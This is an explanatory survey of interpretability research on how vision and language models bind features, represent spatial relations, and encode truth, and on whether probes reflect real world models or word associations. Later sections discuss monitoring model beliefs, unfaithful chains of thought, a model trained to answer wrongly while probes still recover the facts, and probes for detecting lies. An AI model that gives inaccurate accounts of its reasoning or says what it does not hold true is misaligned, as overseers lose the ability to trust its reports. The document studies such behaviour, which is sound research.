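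Binding errors become common when objects share features. The researchers compared grids of objects that were as different as possible with grids that reused a few colours and shapes, and found that the model's index for place was weaker when features were reused. They then replaced the layer 18 activation at the last word with the average activation for an object in the same place in the easier grids, where the objects were distinct.

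| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. As Assouel and colleagues conclude, a poor index for place causes many of the errors. But the replacement also gives the model the right place, so it would improve accuracy no matter what had gone wrong before layer 18.

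Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, suggest why models confuse objects that share features. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, objects with the same colour or the same shape have partly similar vectors, as expected if the model represents colour and shape separately. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from separate features and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination had its own feature. When the model had to find a green T, it also attended to green Ls and red Ts. Separate features let a network represent new combinations, but they also make objects easier to confuse.

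People avoid such confusions by attending to one object at a time. Some models learn to do something similar by writing each object's coordinates before they answer. In one such model, Molmo-7B, attention moved from object to object as it wrote the coordinates, although its training had never directly rewarded this. Other models stopped making binding errors when Haputhanthri and colleagues trained them to write coordinates in this way.

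### What the image encoder and the language model contribute

The image encoder could supply an index for place, or the language model could construct it from the patches. Cui and colleagues distinguished these possibilities using pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column and questions such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?"

The first probes, trained on the encoder's output, classified patches almost perfectly as belonging to the left, middle or right square. They also gave the same answer for the empty background above and below each square, so the information about each square's position fills a vertical strip from the top of the image to the bottom.

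To test whether the language model uses these strips, the researchers took a picture of a row of red, green and blue squares and a second picture with the red and blue squares exchanged. They replaced the vectors for the red square on the left of the first picture with those for the red square on the right of the second, and made the reverse change for the blue square. The colours stayed in place, but the vectors now marked red as the right-hand square and blue as the left-hand one. When the researchers moved whole strips, the model gave the colour at the opposite end of the row. Moving only the squares' vectors didn't reliably change the answer, presumably because the background still marked the original places.

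The language model can also work out the order itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order by taking each square's vectors from a picture in which that square stood alone in the middle, and the background's vectors from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100 to 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Exchanging only the squares' vectors now changed the answer, but only in the language model's middle layers, so those layers must have built their own representation of the order. They may have built it from the fixed sequence in which they still receive the patches.

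In four of the five models, the encoder was the main source. In the fifth, Pixtral-12B, the language model seemed to be the only source. Pixtral-12B answered only 55 per cent of the questions about squares correctly.

Being "to the left of the green square" is a relation because it depends on another square, whereas a square could be "in the left third of the picture" even if it were the only one there. Cui and colleagues tested whether image encoders represent more than position by shifting the whole row, so that the same position held the right-hand square in one picture and the left-hand square in another. A probe trained on both layouts can't succeed using position alone. In both encoders they tested, such probes were at least 98 per cent accurate by the tenth layer, so the vector for a square contains information about where the others are. Probes trained on one layout failed on the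 other, which shows that the encoders also represent position, whereas the order that the language model represents is almost entirely relative.

The same directions can correct models' mistakes about ordinary photographs. When the researchers strengthened them across the whole picture, Qwen2-VL-2B's score on the left-or-right and above-or-below questions rose from 60 to 77 per cent and Gemma-3-4B's from 53 to 65 per cent. Strengthening random directions raised the scores to only 65 and 56 per cent. The paper's headline figures, 82 and 72 per cent, come from choosing the best strength for each photograph, which requires knowing the right answer.

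Directions learned from left and right also corrected a third of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes about above and below, nearly as many as directions learned from above and below did. This suggests that part of the code stands for "first" and "second" along either axis. This code is more general than a feature for "left", but it may only be an index for each object, like those that language models use for items in a list.

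### Relations without captions

All these encoders learned with the help of text, so finding spatial order in them doesn't show that images alone are enough to learn it. Gemma's encoder, for example, learned from captioned pictures, much as CLIP did. Networks trained without captions provide better evidence.

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied sameness and difference, two of Plato's examples. They further trained several image networks to judge whether two objects had the same colour and shape. DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without captions, and CLIP's image network were both right at least 97 per cent of the time on new pictures.

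Both networks processed the images in two stages. In the early layers, patches mostly attended to other patches of the same object, and the networks represented colour and shape separately, so the researchers could change one without affecting the other. From about the middle layers of CLIP's network, patches of one object attended to patches of the other.

A harder task shows more clearly that the networks represent the relation. Each picture contained two pairs of objects, and the network had to judge whether both pairs showed the same relation. For two identical red squares and two identical blue circles, the correct answer was yes, because both pairs are "same". The network therefore had to compare one judgment with another. Lepori and colleagues found one direction for "same" and one for "different" in the fifth layer of CLIP. Adding the "different" direction to the representation of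 a pair of identical objects made the network treat the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "same" direction instead had no such effect. DINOv2 gave similar results, but the other networks didn't.

The comparison is only partly general. When the researchers replaced the colours or shapes with sums of familiar ones, the network could usually still compare them, but it failed with random vectors. Networks with no earlier training got half of the harder judgments right, which is chance. They reached 94 per cent when the researchers also rewarded them for separating colour from shape and for attending in the right order, but only 77 per cent on new combinations of colour and shape. DINOv2 didn't need captions, but it did need "same" and "different" labels, which specified the relevant relation.

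To detect an object, a network has to represent that certain patches of an image belong together. Yihao Li, Konrad Kording and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, report that several image networks represent whether two patches belong to the same object. These include DINO, which learned from images alone, without labels, as well as CLIP and a network trained on category labels. The information guides attention, and removing it makes the networks perform worse. It was much weaker in MAE, which also learned from images alone but by filling in missing patches. The strength of this information therefore depends on the training task, not on whether the training includes language.

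The networks may be doing something simpler than recognising objects, partly grouping patches because they are close together and look alike. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds that the networks are less likely to group two patches of the same object when the patches are farther apart, whatever the object's size. They also group two separate objects more readily if both belong to the same class. Two dogs side by side could therefore be partly grouped as one object. But the grouping still works when something partly hides the object, which is harder to explain by distance alone.

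These studies suggest that models can learn to represent relations from images alone, at least sameness and belonging together. Both relations are symmetric, so the two items don't have different roles. The evidence for directional relations, such as being to the left of something, comes from encoders trained with text, so it is unclear whether learning them requires language. If it does, captions alone don't seem to be enough, because CLIP was trained on 400 million of them and still did little better than chance on the test with the horse and the grass.

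## Whether word co-occurrence explains the probe results

CLIP could match most pictures with their captions without representing relations, and a similar worry applies to probes on language models. Texts about Lyon share many words with texts about other French cities. A probe that places Lyon correctly on a map may therefore rely on which words usually appear near "Lyon", and the model may not contain a map.

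### Rerunning the probes on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation by repeating published analyses with static word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. A static embedding gives each word a single vector, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in longer names and sentences, which discards word order. Anything a probe can decode from these averages must come from word associations.

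The four analyses concerned place, time, pain and emotion. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained linear probes on Llama 2 to predict the coordinates of nearly 40,000 places and the years in which over 37,000 historical figures died. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found a direction in 25 models that separates sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear and other controls. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues had found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the emotions of characters in short stories. Their stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions.

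| What the probe predicts | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places (*R*²) | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death (*R*²) | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain or a control sentence (AUC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Which of twelve emotions (AUC) | 0.84–0.88 | No comparable figure |

An *R*² of 0 means the probe predicts no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random example of the target above a random example of something else, so random guessing gives 0.5.

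Static vectors also passed several controls that the original researchers had used to rule out simple explanations. The probes for places did well on places they hadn't been trained on. The instructions for the emotion stories banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms, but the averaged vectors still identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with 11 per cent for always choosing the most common one. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest can contain many words associated with desperation without using "desperate". The static direction for pain gave low scores to injuries that the text described as painless, as the models' directions did.

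The language models did better than the static embeddings in some respects. The pain directions in every language model separated pain from intense positive experiences, while those in the static embeddings did so only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. On places and dates, most of the language models' advantage came from choosing the right country or century. Guessing the average location of places in the correct country gives an *R*² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for the static embedding GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, no representation predicted the coordinates of places there as well as guessing their average.

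Part of the remaining gap comes from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which give each person or place its own vector. These matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and reached 0.79 on coordinates, where the model reached about 0.9. The comparison favours the static vectors, because Barenholtz had already matched each name to the right article and the lists of people and places also came from Wikipedia. Even so, Llama's median error in locating places was about 760 kilometres, compared with about 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors.

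Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even on new items, can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, and that researchers should report how well static vectors do on the same test. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack models of the world. The largest model Barenholtz ran was Llama-2-7B, and the comparison doesn't cover experiments in which researchers change a model's activations and observe what it does.

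### How a map gets into word counts

It may seem surprising that counting words can recover a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain it by showing that how often texts mention two places together depends mostly on the distance between them. Standard methods for making static embeddings choose the vectors *w* so that, approximately,

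*wᵢ* · *wⱼ* = log( *Pᵢⱼ* / (*Pᵢ Pⱼ*) ),

where *Pᵢⱼ* is how often words *i* and *j* appear close together and *PᵢPⱼ* is how often they would do so by chance.

Take four American cities at the corners of a rough square: Seattle in the north-west, Boston in the north-east, San Diego in the south-west and Miami in the south-east. Suppose that cities on the same side of the square appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, which makes the logarithm 0. Suppose that cities at opposite corners appear together only 14 per cent as often as that, which makes it about −2, and that each name appears near another mention of itself about seven times as often, which makes it about 2. These vectors fit all the counts:

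| City | Vector |
|---|---|
| Seattle | (−1, 1) |
| Boston | (1, 1) |
| San Diego | (−1, −1) |
| Miami | (1, −1) |

For example, Seattle and Boston give −1 + 1 = 0, while Seattle and Miami give −1 − 1 = −2. Each city's first number is its position from west to east and its second is its position from south to north, although the counts contained no coordinates. Rotating the square would fit the counts equally well, but a linear probe can correct for the rotation after training on a few cities with known locations.

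Real places are less regular, but the result is similar. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated what the vectors should look like if only distance mattered, and the calculation matched both word embeddings and a language model's activations well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other patterns, such as the chords in Bach's chorales.

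Co-occurrence can explain how words are arranged even if those words don't appear together. The vectors for the months form a circle, with December next to January, and the circle remained after Karkada and colleagues removed every count of two months appearing together. The rest of the vocabulary is enough to put the months in order, because "ski" often appears with December and "beach" with August. Barenholtz found similar clues to where places are. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western places are closer to those for American universities such as Purdue.

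### Earlier warnings about probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a separate concern, that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading a property from the activations. Their example task was labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

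On ELMo, an early language model, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task but 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. The more flexible probe's high score was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Control tasks also have limitations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, after a method that seemed highly selective on another test scored 74 per cent on them. A control task also has to allow the same shortcut that a probe might take on the real task. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the random labels depend on the position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone gave some information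 about the right answer.

A probe can pass a control task and still rely on word associations. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used randomly shuffled labels as a control for probes of geography. Such a control can show that the activations contain information about location, but not that the network helped produce it. According to Barenholtz, they also found that three language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than static vectors.

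A network may not use what a probe can decode, as the models that counted objects showed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that networks can encode properties of language that their task doesn't require. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simple example using strings of nested brackets, where the next closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could decode which bracket that was, how deep the nesting went, and a measure of distance. Deleting the information about depth and distance had almost no effect on the network's performance, but blocking attention to the open bracket ruined it.

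A model can also fail to use information it needs to answer correctly. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 74 per cent of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly.

### Tests that word associations can't pass

Three kinds of experiment avoid Barenholtz's criticism.

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average word vector, so a probe on static vectors must give the same answer for both. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) trained probes on ordinary sentences to distinguish subjects from objects, then tested them on sentences with the two swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In the later layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes classified the nouns accurately in both versions, but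 in early layers they relied mostly on the role each noun usually has. This reliance can't be seen in the average score on ordinary sentences, because most nouns there have their usual roles.

Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled the sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained new probes on them. Accuracy on nouns in unusual roles fell almost to chance, so rough information about which noun came first wasn't enough to identify those roles.

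A difference between the two versions may not be a difference in who did what. Denning and colleagues found that in all four of their models, the whole activation vector for "the lawyer saved the author" was more similar to the one for "the author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "the author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the first sentence to be more similar to the passive one. A good test therefore includes passives.

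In experiments like Feng and Steinhardt's, researchers swap the binding inside the network without changing any words in the prompt. The associations between the words stay the same, so they can't explain why the answer changes to the one the new binding predicts.

**Using new fillers.** A probe that has learned only what goes with "doctor" and "nurse" should fail on "plumber" and "baker". This test is weak without role reversal, because new nouns can resemble familiar ones. Static vectors did well on new cities because a new French city appears near mostly the same words as the old ones. When every new noun is the agent in half the sentences and the patient in the other half, that resemblance doesn't help. Dawlah and colleagues' probes passed the role-reversal test but failed on new pairs at the end of the sentence.

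### One finding that passes and one that doesn't

Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags pass all three tests. Swapping the tags reversed which person went with which country even though the words stayed the same, and tags taken from prompts about other subjects still worked. Word associations can't explain this, but the tags may only mark which things go together.

Dai and colleagues' relation index is closer to representing a relation, but the evidence that it transfers to new subject matter is weaker. They did try to avoid a related shortcut. If a model is asked where "Jose is now living", it could find similar words earlier in the text and copy the city that followed them. The researchers instead asked "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which doesn't repeat the wording around the answer.

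Gurnee and Tegmark's result on coordinates doesn't rule out word co-occurrence as the explanation. Their probes use single place names, so there are no roles to reverse, and decoding alone doesn't test the effect of changing the activations. The probes work on new places, but so do probes on static word vectors, and in Barenholtz's tests neither worked on a new continent. The model may still use a map of these places, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that.

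### Whether co-occurrence is already relational knowledge

One could object that a rich enough record of which words appear together *is* knowledge of relations. In the example of the four cities, the vectors correctly put Seattle farther from Miami than from Boston, which is a relation between the cities. It would be strange to dismiss this because it came from counting words. Karkada and colleagues also cite evidence that language models use such patterns in calculations, such as working out which month comes five months after November. Whether vectors learned from text are about the actual cities is a separate question.

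The objection is right about relations that stay the same from one text to the next. Seattle's location is fixed, so co-occurrence statistics from millions of sentences can be used to locate it. But those statistics can't show who did what to whom in a new sentence that reverses a familiar pair, such as "man bites dog". In the formula above, *Pᵢⱼ* equals *Pⱼᵢ*, so there is only one number for "dog" and "man", regardless of which one bites the other.

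A richer record could include word order, which would show that "dog bit man" is much more common than "man bit dog". This would help identify the subject of most sentences. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite experiments in which people could usually guess a sentence's subject without seeing the word order. But for "the man bit the dog", the richer record would suggest the wrong subject, because the event it describes is unusual.

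A record of word co-occurrence could also include the pattern that the noun before the verb in an active sentence names the one who acts, whatever that noun is. This pattern would correctly identify the onion as the one acting in "the onion chopped the chef". But a pattern that holds for any noun doesn't depend on which words appear together. A network that applied it to new sentences would be binding nouns to roles, even if it had learned to do so entirely from the statistics of text.

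## From representing a proposition to holding it true

A language model can work out that the onion did the chopping in "the onion chopped the chef" without taking the sentence to be true. To hold a proposition true, a model would also need a state that differs between a report and a story with the same content.

### Content and force

Frege separated the content of a statement from its force, which is what a speaker does with it, such as asserting it or asking about it. He gave assertion its own sign, ⊢. According to *From the Notebooks to the Investigations and Beyond* (2025), the sign expresses that someone acknowledges the content as true.

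The British philosopher Peter Geach built on this distinction in a 1965 paper called "Assertion". His point applies to arguments like this one:

- If the cup is red, it is mine.
- The cup is red.
- So the cup is mine.

"If the cup is red, it is mine" doesn't assert that the cup is red, because someone who thinks the cup is blue could say it. But "the cup is red" has to mean the same thing there as it does on its own, or we couldn't combine the two sentences to conclude that the cup is mine. So asserting can't be part of what the words mean. Geach used this argument against the theory that to call something bad is simply to condemn it, since a person who begins a sentence with "if lying is bad" hasn't condemned lying.

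To follow the argument "if the cup is red, it is mine; the cup is red; so it is mine", a network needs a representation of the cup's being red that it can match between the two premises. If it also affirms that the cup is red, something else must be present when it processes the plain statement and absent when it processes only the "if" clause. A feature that responds to the words "it is true that" wouldn't meet this condition, because it would also respond to "if it is true that the cup is red, it is mine", which doesn't assert that the cup is red.

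Assertion is also connected to belief. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe it" could be true, yet nobody can sincerely assert it. Philosophers call this puzzle Moore's paradox. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests language models on what speakers can sincerely assert, using scenes in which Robin tells Casey which of three gates are closed. A model could apply the rules for what Robin can sincerely assert without itself believing anything about the gates.

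### Reading whole propositions

Researchers have to find a proposition in a model before they can ask whether the model affirms it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for propositions in two early models, BART and T5. They used instructions for pouring, mixing and draining beakers of coloured liquid, and transcripts of a text game with keys, chests and doors. In the game, a proposition such as *contains(chest, key)* can be true, false or, if the player hasn't looked in the chest yet, unknown.

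Their probe received two vectors. For the first, the researchers wrote the proposition as a sentence, ran it through the same model and averaged the vectors of its words. The second was the average of the model's vectors at the words for the relevant objects in the text. The probe then classified the proposition as true, false or unknown. Because the proposition was part of the input, a single probe could handle every proposition. The table shows how often the probe correctly classified every proposition about an object or pair of objects.

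| Source of the answer | Beakers (%) | Text game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| No language model | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The models' representations clearly add information, but for the beakers they improve on assuming no change by only about 13 points. The probe got every fact about a situation right in at most 14 per cent of the beaker texts and about half of the game texts. Li and colleagues also report that changing these representations predictably changed the text the models then wrote.

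In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built each proposition from its parts. They gave Tulu-2-13B descriptions of two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and so on. Each possible value, such as *nurse*, has its own direction, and the probe outputs the value whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if no match is strong enough.

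The method then uses the binding tags from Feng and Steinhardt's earlier work to determine whether the nurse is Greg or Laura. To find where the model keeps these tags, the researchers first moved the two people's tags to their midpoint and did the same for the attributes' tags. This left the model no better than chance at matching people with attributes. They then shifted the activation at a name by *x* and at an attribute by *y*, and measured *F*(*x*, *y*), the probability of the right answer.

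Suppose *x* and *y* are single numbers that start at zero, and *F* = 0.5 + 0.1*xy*. Changing only one of them leaves *F* at 0.5. Raising both by 1 increases *F* to 0.6, and moving them by 1 in opposite directions lowers it to 0.4. The second derivative with respect to *x* and *y* is 0.1, which measures how strongly *F* rises when the two changes match. In the model, *x* and *y* each have 5,120 numbers, so the derivative is a 5,120 by 5,120 grid. Feng and colleagues found that its 50 strongest directions were enough to swap which attribute went with which name. They call the space spanned by these directions the binding subspace, and their method matches each attribute to the name most similar to it in that subspace.

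They trained the probes only on sentences made from templates, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. The score below is the number of propositions that appear in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if the correct list has six propositions and the probe lists five of them plus one wrong one, it scores 5/7, or 0.71.

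| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

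When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with 50 random directions, the score on the templates fell to 0.33, which is the score (3/9) for finding all the attributes but assigning half of them to the wrong person. The probes did much worse on less regular texts. They got all six propositions right for 97 per cent of the templates, but for only 55 per cent of the short stories and 26 per cent of the Spanish ones. When a text had three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

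Feng and colleagues describe the propositions as the model's beliefs about the passage. The results with "Always answer the opposite" show that the model keeps track of what the passage says while answering something else. But a person can also keep track of what a passage says without believing it. The method would probably fail Geach's test too. It has only one relation for each kind of attribute, so the word "nurse" always yields *WorksAs*, and the method never reads the relation from the activations. It also doesn't check for "not" or "if", so it would presumably extract the same two propositions from "if Greg is a nurse, Laura is a physicist" as from "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist".

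### Keeping a log of thoughts

Chalmers wants interpretability to recover the attitude as well as the proposition. He proposes "thought logging", which would list an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He suggests limiting the log to active states, because anyone who believes *p* is also disposed to believe "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a log that included dispositions would never end. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, he counts any state that functions like an attitude as one. In this sense a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70.

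Chalmers doesn't think any existing method can produce such a log. Causal tracing uses activation patching to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers can then edit the model to place the tower in Rome, but the edited model still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only one fact at a time. Probes usually need a separate label for each proposition, and someone has to know which propositions are true. He sees Feng and colleagues' way of building propositions from parts as a promising but very restricted exception.

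Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. One study extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. But these are mostly concepts, and some may not even be concepts. For example, a feature that is active when the model flatters someone may mark a habit of flattery rather than a thought about it. Chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, already consist of sentences and can state goals and probabilities. But they often give an inaccurate or incomplete account of what led to the answer.

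In the draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Anna Tsvetkov objects that networks may contain only separate concepts, which researchers then assemble into propositions. Tsvetkov grants that a probe can decode from a network's activations whether a chest contains a key. But the network might represent the chest and the key separately, with learned associations between them, and the probe might be what combines them. Tsvetkov doesn't think binding tags solve this problem. Adding the same tag to "Bob" and "Peru" doesn't create a single representation of Bob's living in Peru, just as putting the same label on two files doesn't merge them, and the tag also leaves out the relation "lives in".

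The missing relation is a real gap. The rest of the objection is less convincing, because the model's answers change when researchers swap the tags. Tsvetkov argues that an intervention on one concept could affect an answer merely because the concepts are statistically associated, but swapping tags doesn't change those associations. Tsvetkov's example of real integration is placing the parts side by side in one longer vector. A transformer already holds the vectors for "Bob", "lives" and "Peru" side by side at different positions. Whether they amount to a proposition seems to depend on what later layers do with them, and storing them in one vector wouldn't settle that. McCoy and colleagues did, however, find whole sentences in the single vector at a full stop.

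The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises a different problem, which it traces to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several sets of attitudes may fit a system's behaviour and internal organisation equally well. For example, a chess program that moves its queen to f8 may want to win and judge that the move wins, or want to lose and judge that it loses. Its other moves would probably rule out one of these interpretations, but Quine and Davidson argued that rival interpretations can fit all the evidence. If so, no single log is uniquely correct, and a log's contents depend partly on the writer's choices.

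This matters more for the theory of attitudes than for monitoring. Two logs that fit all the evidence must also agree on what the system will do, including what it would do if researchers changed its activations, so a monitor could use either. Researchers don't yet have even one reliable log, which is the more pressing problem.

### Searching for a direction for truth

If a network affirms some propositions and not others, one might hope to find a direction in its activations that separates them. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for one without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each question into a pair, such as "Is a dog an animal? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Is a dog an animal? No" (*x*⁻), and trained a probe *p* to reduce

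(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The term on the right stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to both. Averaged across six models, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

But as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023, any yes-or-no property of the questions behaves like this too. For example, if *p*(*x*⁺) is 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) is 0 for questions that mention a banana, and the reverse for all other questions, both terms are always zero. In their experiments, when the researchers added one of two random words to each text, the method often found which word they had added instead of the answer. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often found her opinion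 instead.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann similarly argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe could meet Burns and colleagues' conditions by tracking common opinion, because what most people believe is also roughly consistent under negation. They also took probes that worked on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, where accuracy often fell to around chance. A probe that had learned only that "Paris" goes with "France" would fail in this way, since it would also accept "Paris is not in France."

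Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested language models on simple statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". In larger models, a direction in the activations that separated true from false statements on one subject often did so on others. Moving activations along this direction made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse, which suggests the direction didn't just track how likely the text was. In some models, however, the direction for plain statements differed from the one for negated statements.

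Later tests use more varied statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For most of these, it replaces mechanical negations with natural ones. The opposite of "water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" can be "water is composed of nitrogen and carbon", so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "not".

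*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a simplified transformer to explain why a network that only predicts text might have a direction for truth. The model reads one statement and then has to complete another. If the first is true, the text is probably reliable, so the model should predict the right answer to the second with more confidence. In this model, the activation vector is shorter after a true statement than after a false one. A linear probe can't detect a difference in length alone, but transformers also rescale their vectors, and the paper proves that this makes true and false statements linearly separable.

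A small example shows how rescaling can do this. Suppose true statements give the vectors (1, 1) or (1, −1), while false ones give (1, 3) or (1, −3). No straight line separates the two groups, because both have the same midpoint, (1, 0). After we divide each vector by its length, the first number is 0.71 for true statements and 0.32 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

In the simplified model, a statement counts as true if it gives the answer that the training text pairs with the subject. If the training text had consistently paired Zagreb with Japan, such a direction would mark "Zagreb is in Japan" as true. So this mechanism doesn't separate what the model holds true from what is in its training text, although it does involve more than recognising that two words occur together.

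One experiment separates truth from what people have believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe like Marks and Tegmark's to claims that people accepted in some past era, such as that the sun goes round the earth (my example). The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of the era believed from falsehoods that they didn't. Its direction was almost at right angles to the direction for truth, so the models seem to represent "people then believed this" separately from "this is true". This is some evidence against the worry about common opinion, but it concerns past opinions, not those that fill today's training text. The paper also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

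### Supposed, quoted and insincere statements

Almost all the statements in these experiments stand on their own. Geach's test requires the same content in different settings.

A statement can be true in a story and false in the world. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in Conan Doyle's stories, but Holmes never existed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls agreement with the world "factuality" and agreement with the text "contextual truthfulness". A model that processes novels and news has to keep track of both.

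*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes do generally respond to context. It compared the probabilities that three kinds of probe, tested on four models, assigned to a sentence after texts that supported it, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. Moving a premise's representation along the direction the probe had found also moved related conclusions along that direction. This is closer to affirmation than decoding alone, because the premise's position affects how the model represents what follows from it. But irrelevant contexts also had a sizeable effect, and they shouldn't affect a representation of truth.

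The experiment closest to Geach's example is in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). A short text states, in random order, what colour Anna believes a cup is and what colour it actually is. The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". Models default to the real colour when completing "The cup is", so they don't treat everything the text mentions as equally established.

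As its title indicates, the paper attributes the difference between believed and real colours to how the model routes information, rather than to separate places for each. The researchers ran their interventions on several models, including Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Such routing would fit Frege's distinction well, since the content would have the same kind of representation wherever it occurs, and the model would use it differently depending on whether the text presents it as fact or as Anna's opinion. However, "in fact" only marks what the text presents as real, so the model could distinguish that from Anna's opinion without accepting either.

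Models also respond to small differences in wording. Saying "Anna knows the cup is red" implies that the cup is red, while saying "Anna thinks the cup is red" doesn't. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined 41 open models and found that verbs like "thinks" made them more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to a character. The effect was stronger in larger models, and people showed the same tendency. So models pick up a cue about whether a speaker endorses a statement, but they could learn it from how people use the two verbs.

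When a model lies, it says something it doesn't hold true, so a probe for affirmation should be able to detect lies. This is hard to test with the usual training examples, which come from prompts that tell a model either to be honest or to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the model always obeys, the examples where the prompt asked for a lie are exactly those where the model said something false. More examples of that kind can't show whether a probe detects the instruction to lie or the falsehood of what the model said.

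Making the model give the same statement under both instructions has the opposite problem. If 20 per cent of the statements are false, the label "told to lie" matches the statement's falsity in 80 per cent of the honest cases, where the label doesn't apply and the statement is true, and in 20 per cent of the dishonest ones. The average is 50 per cent whatever the share of false statements, so the labels give a probe trained on them no information about whether the statements are false.

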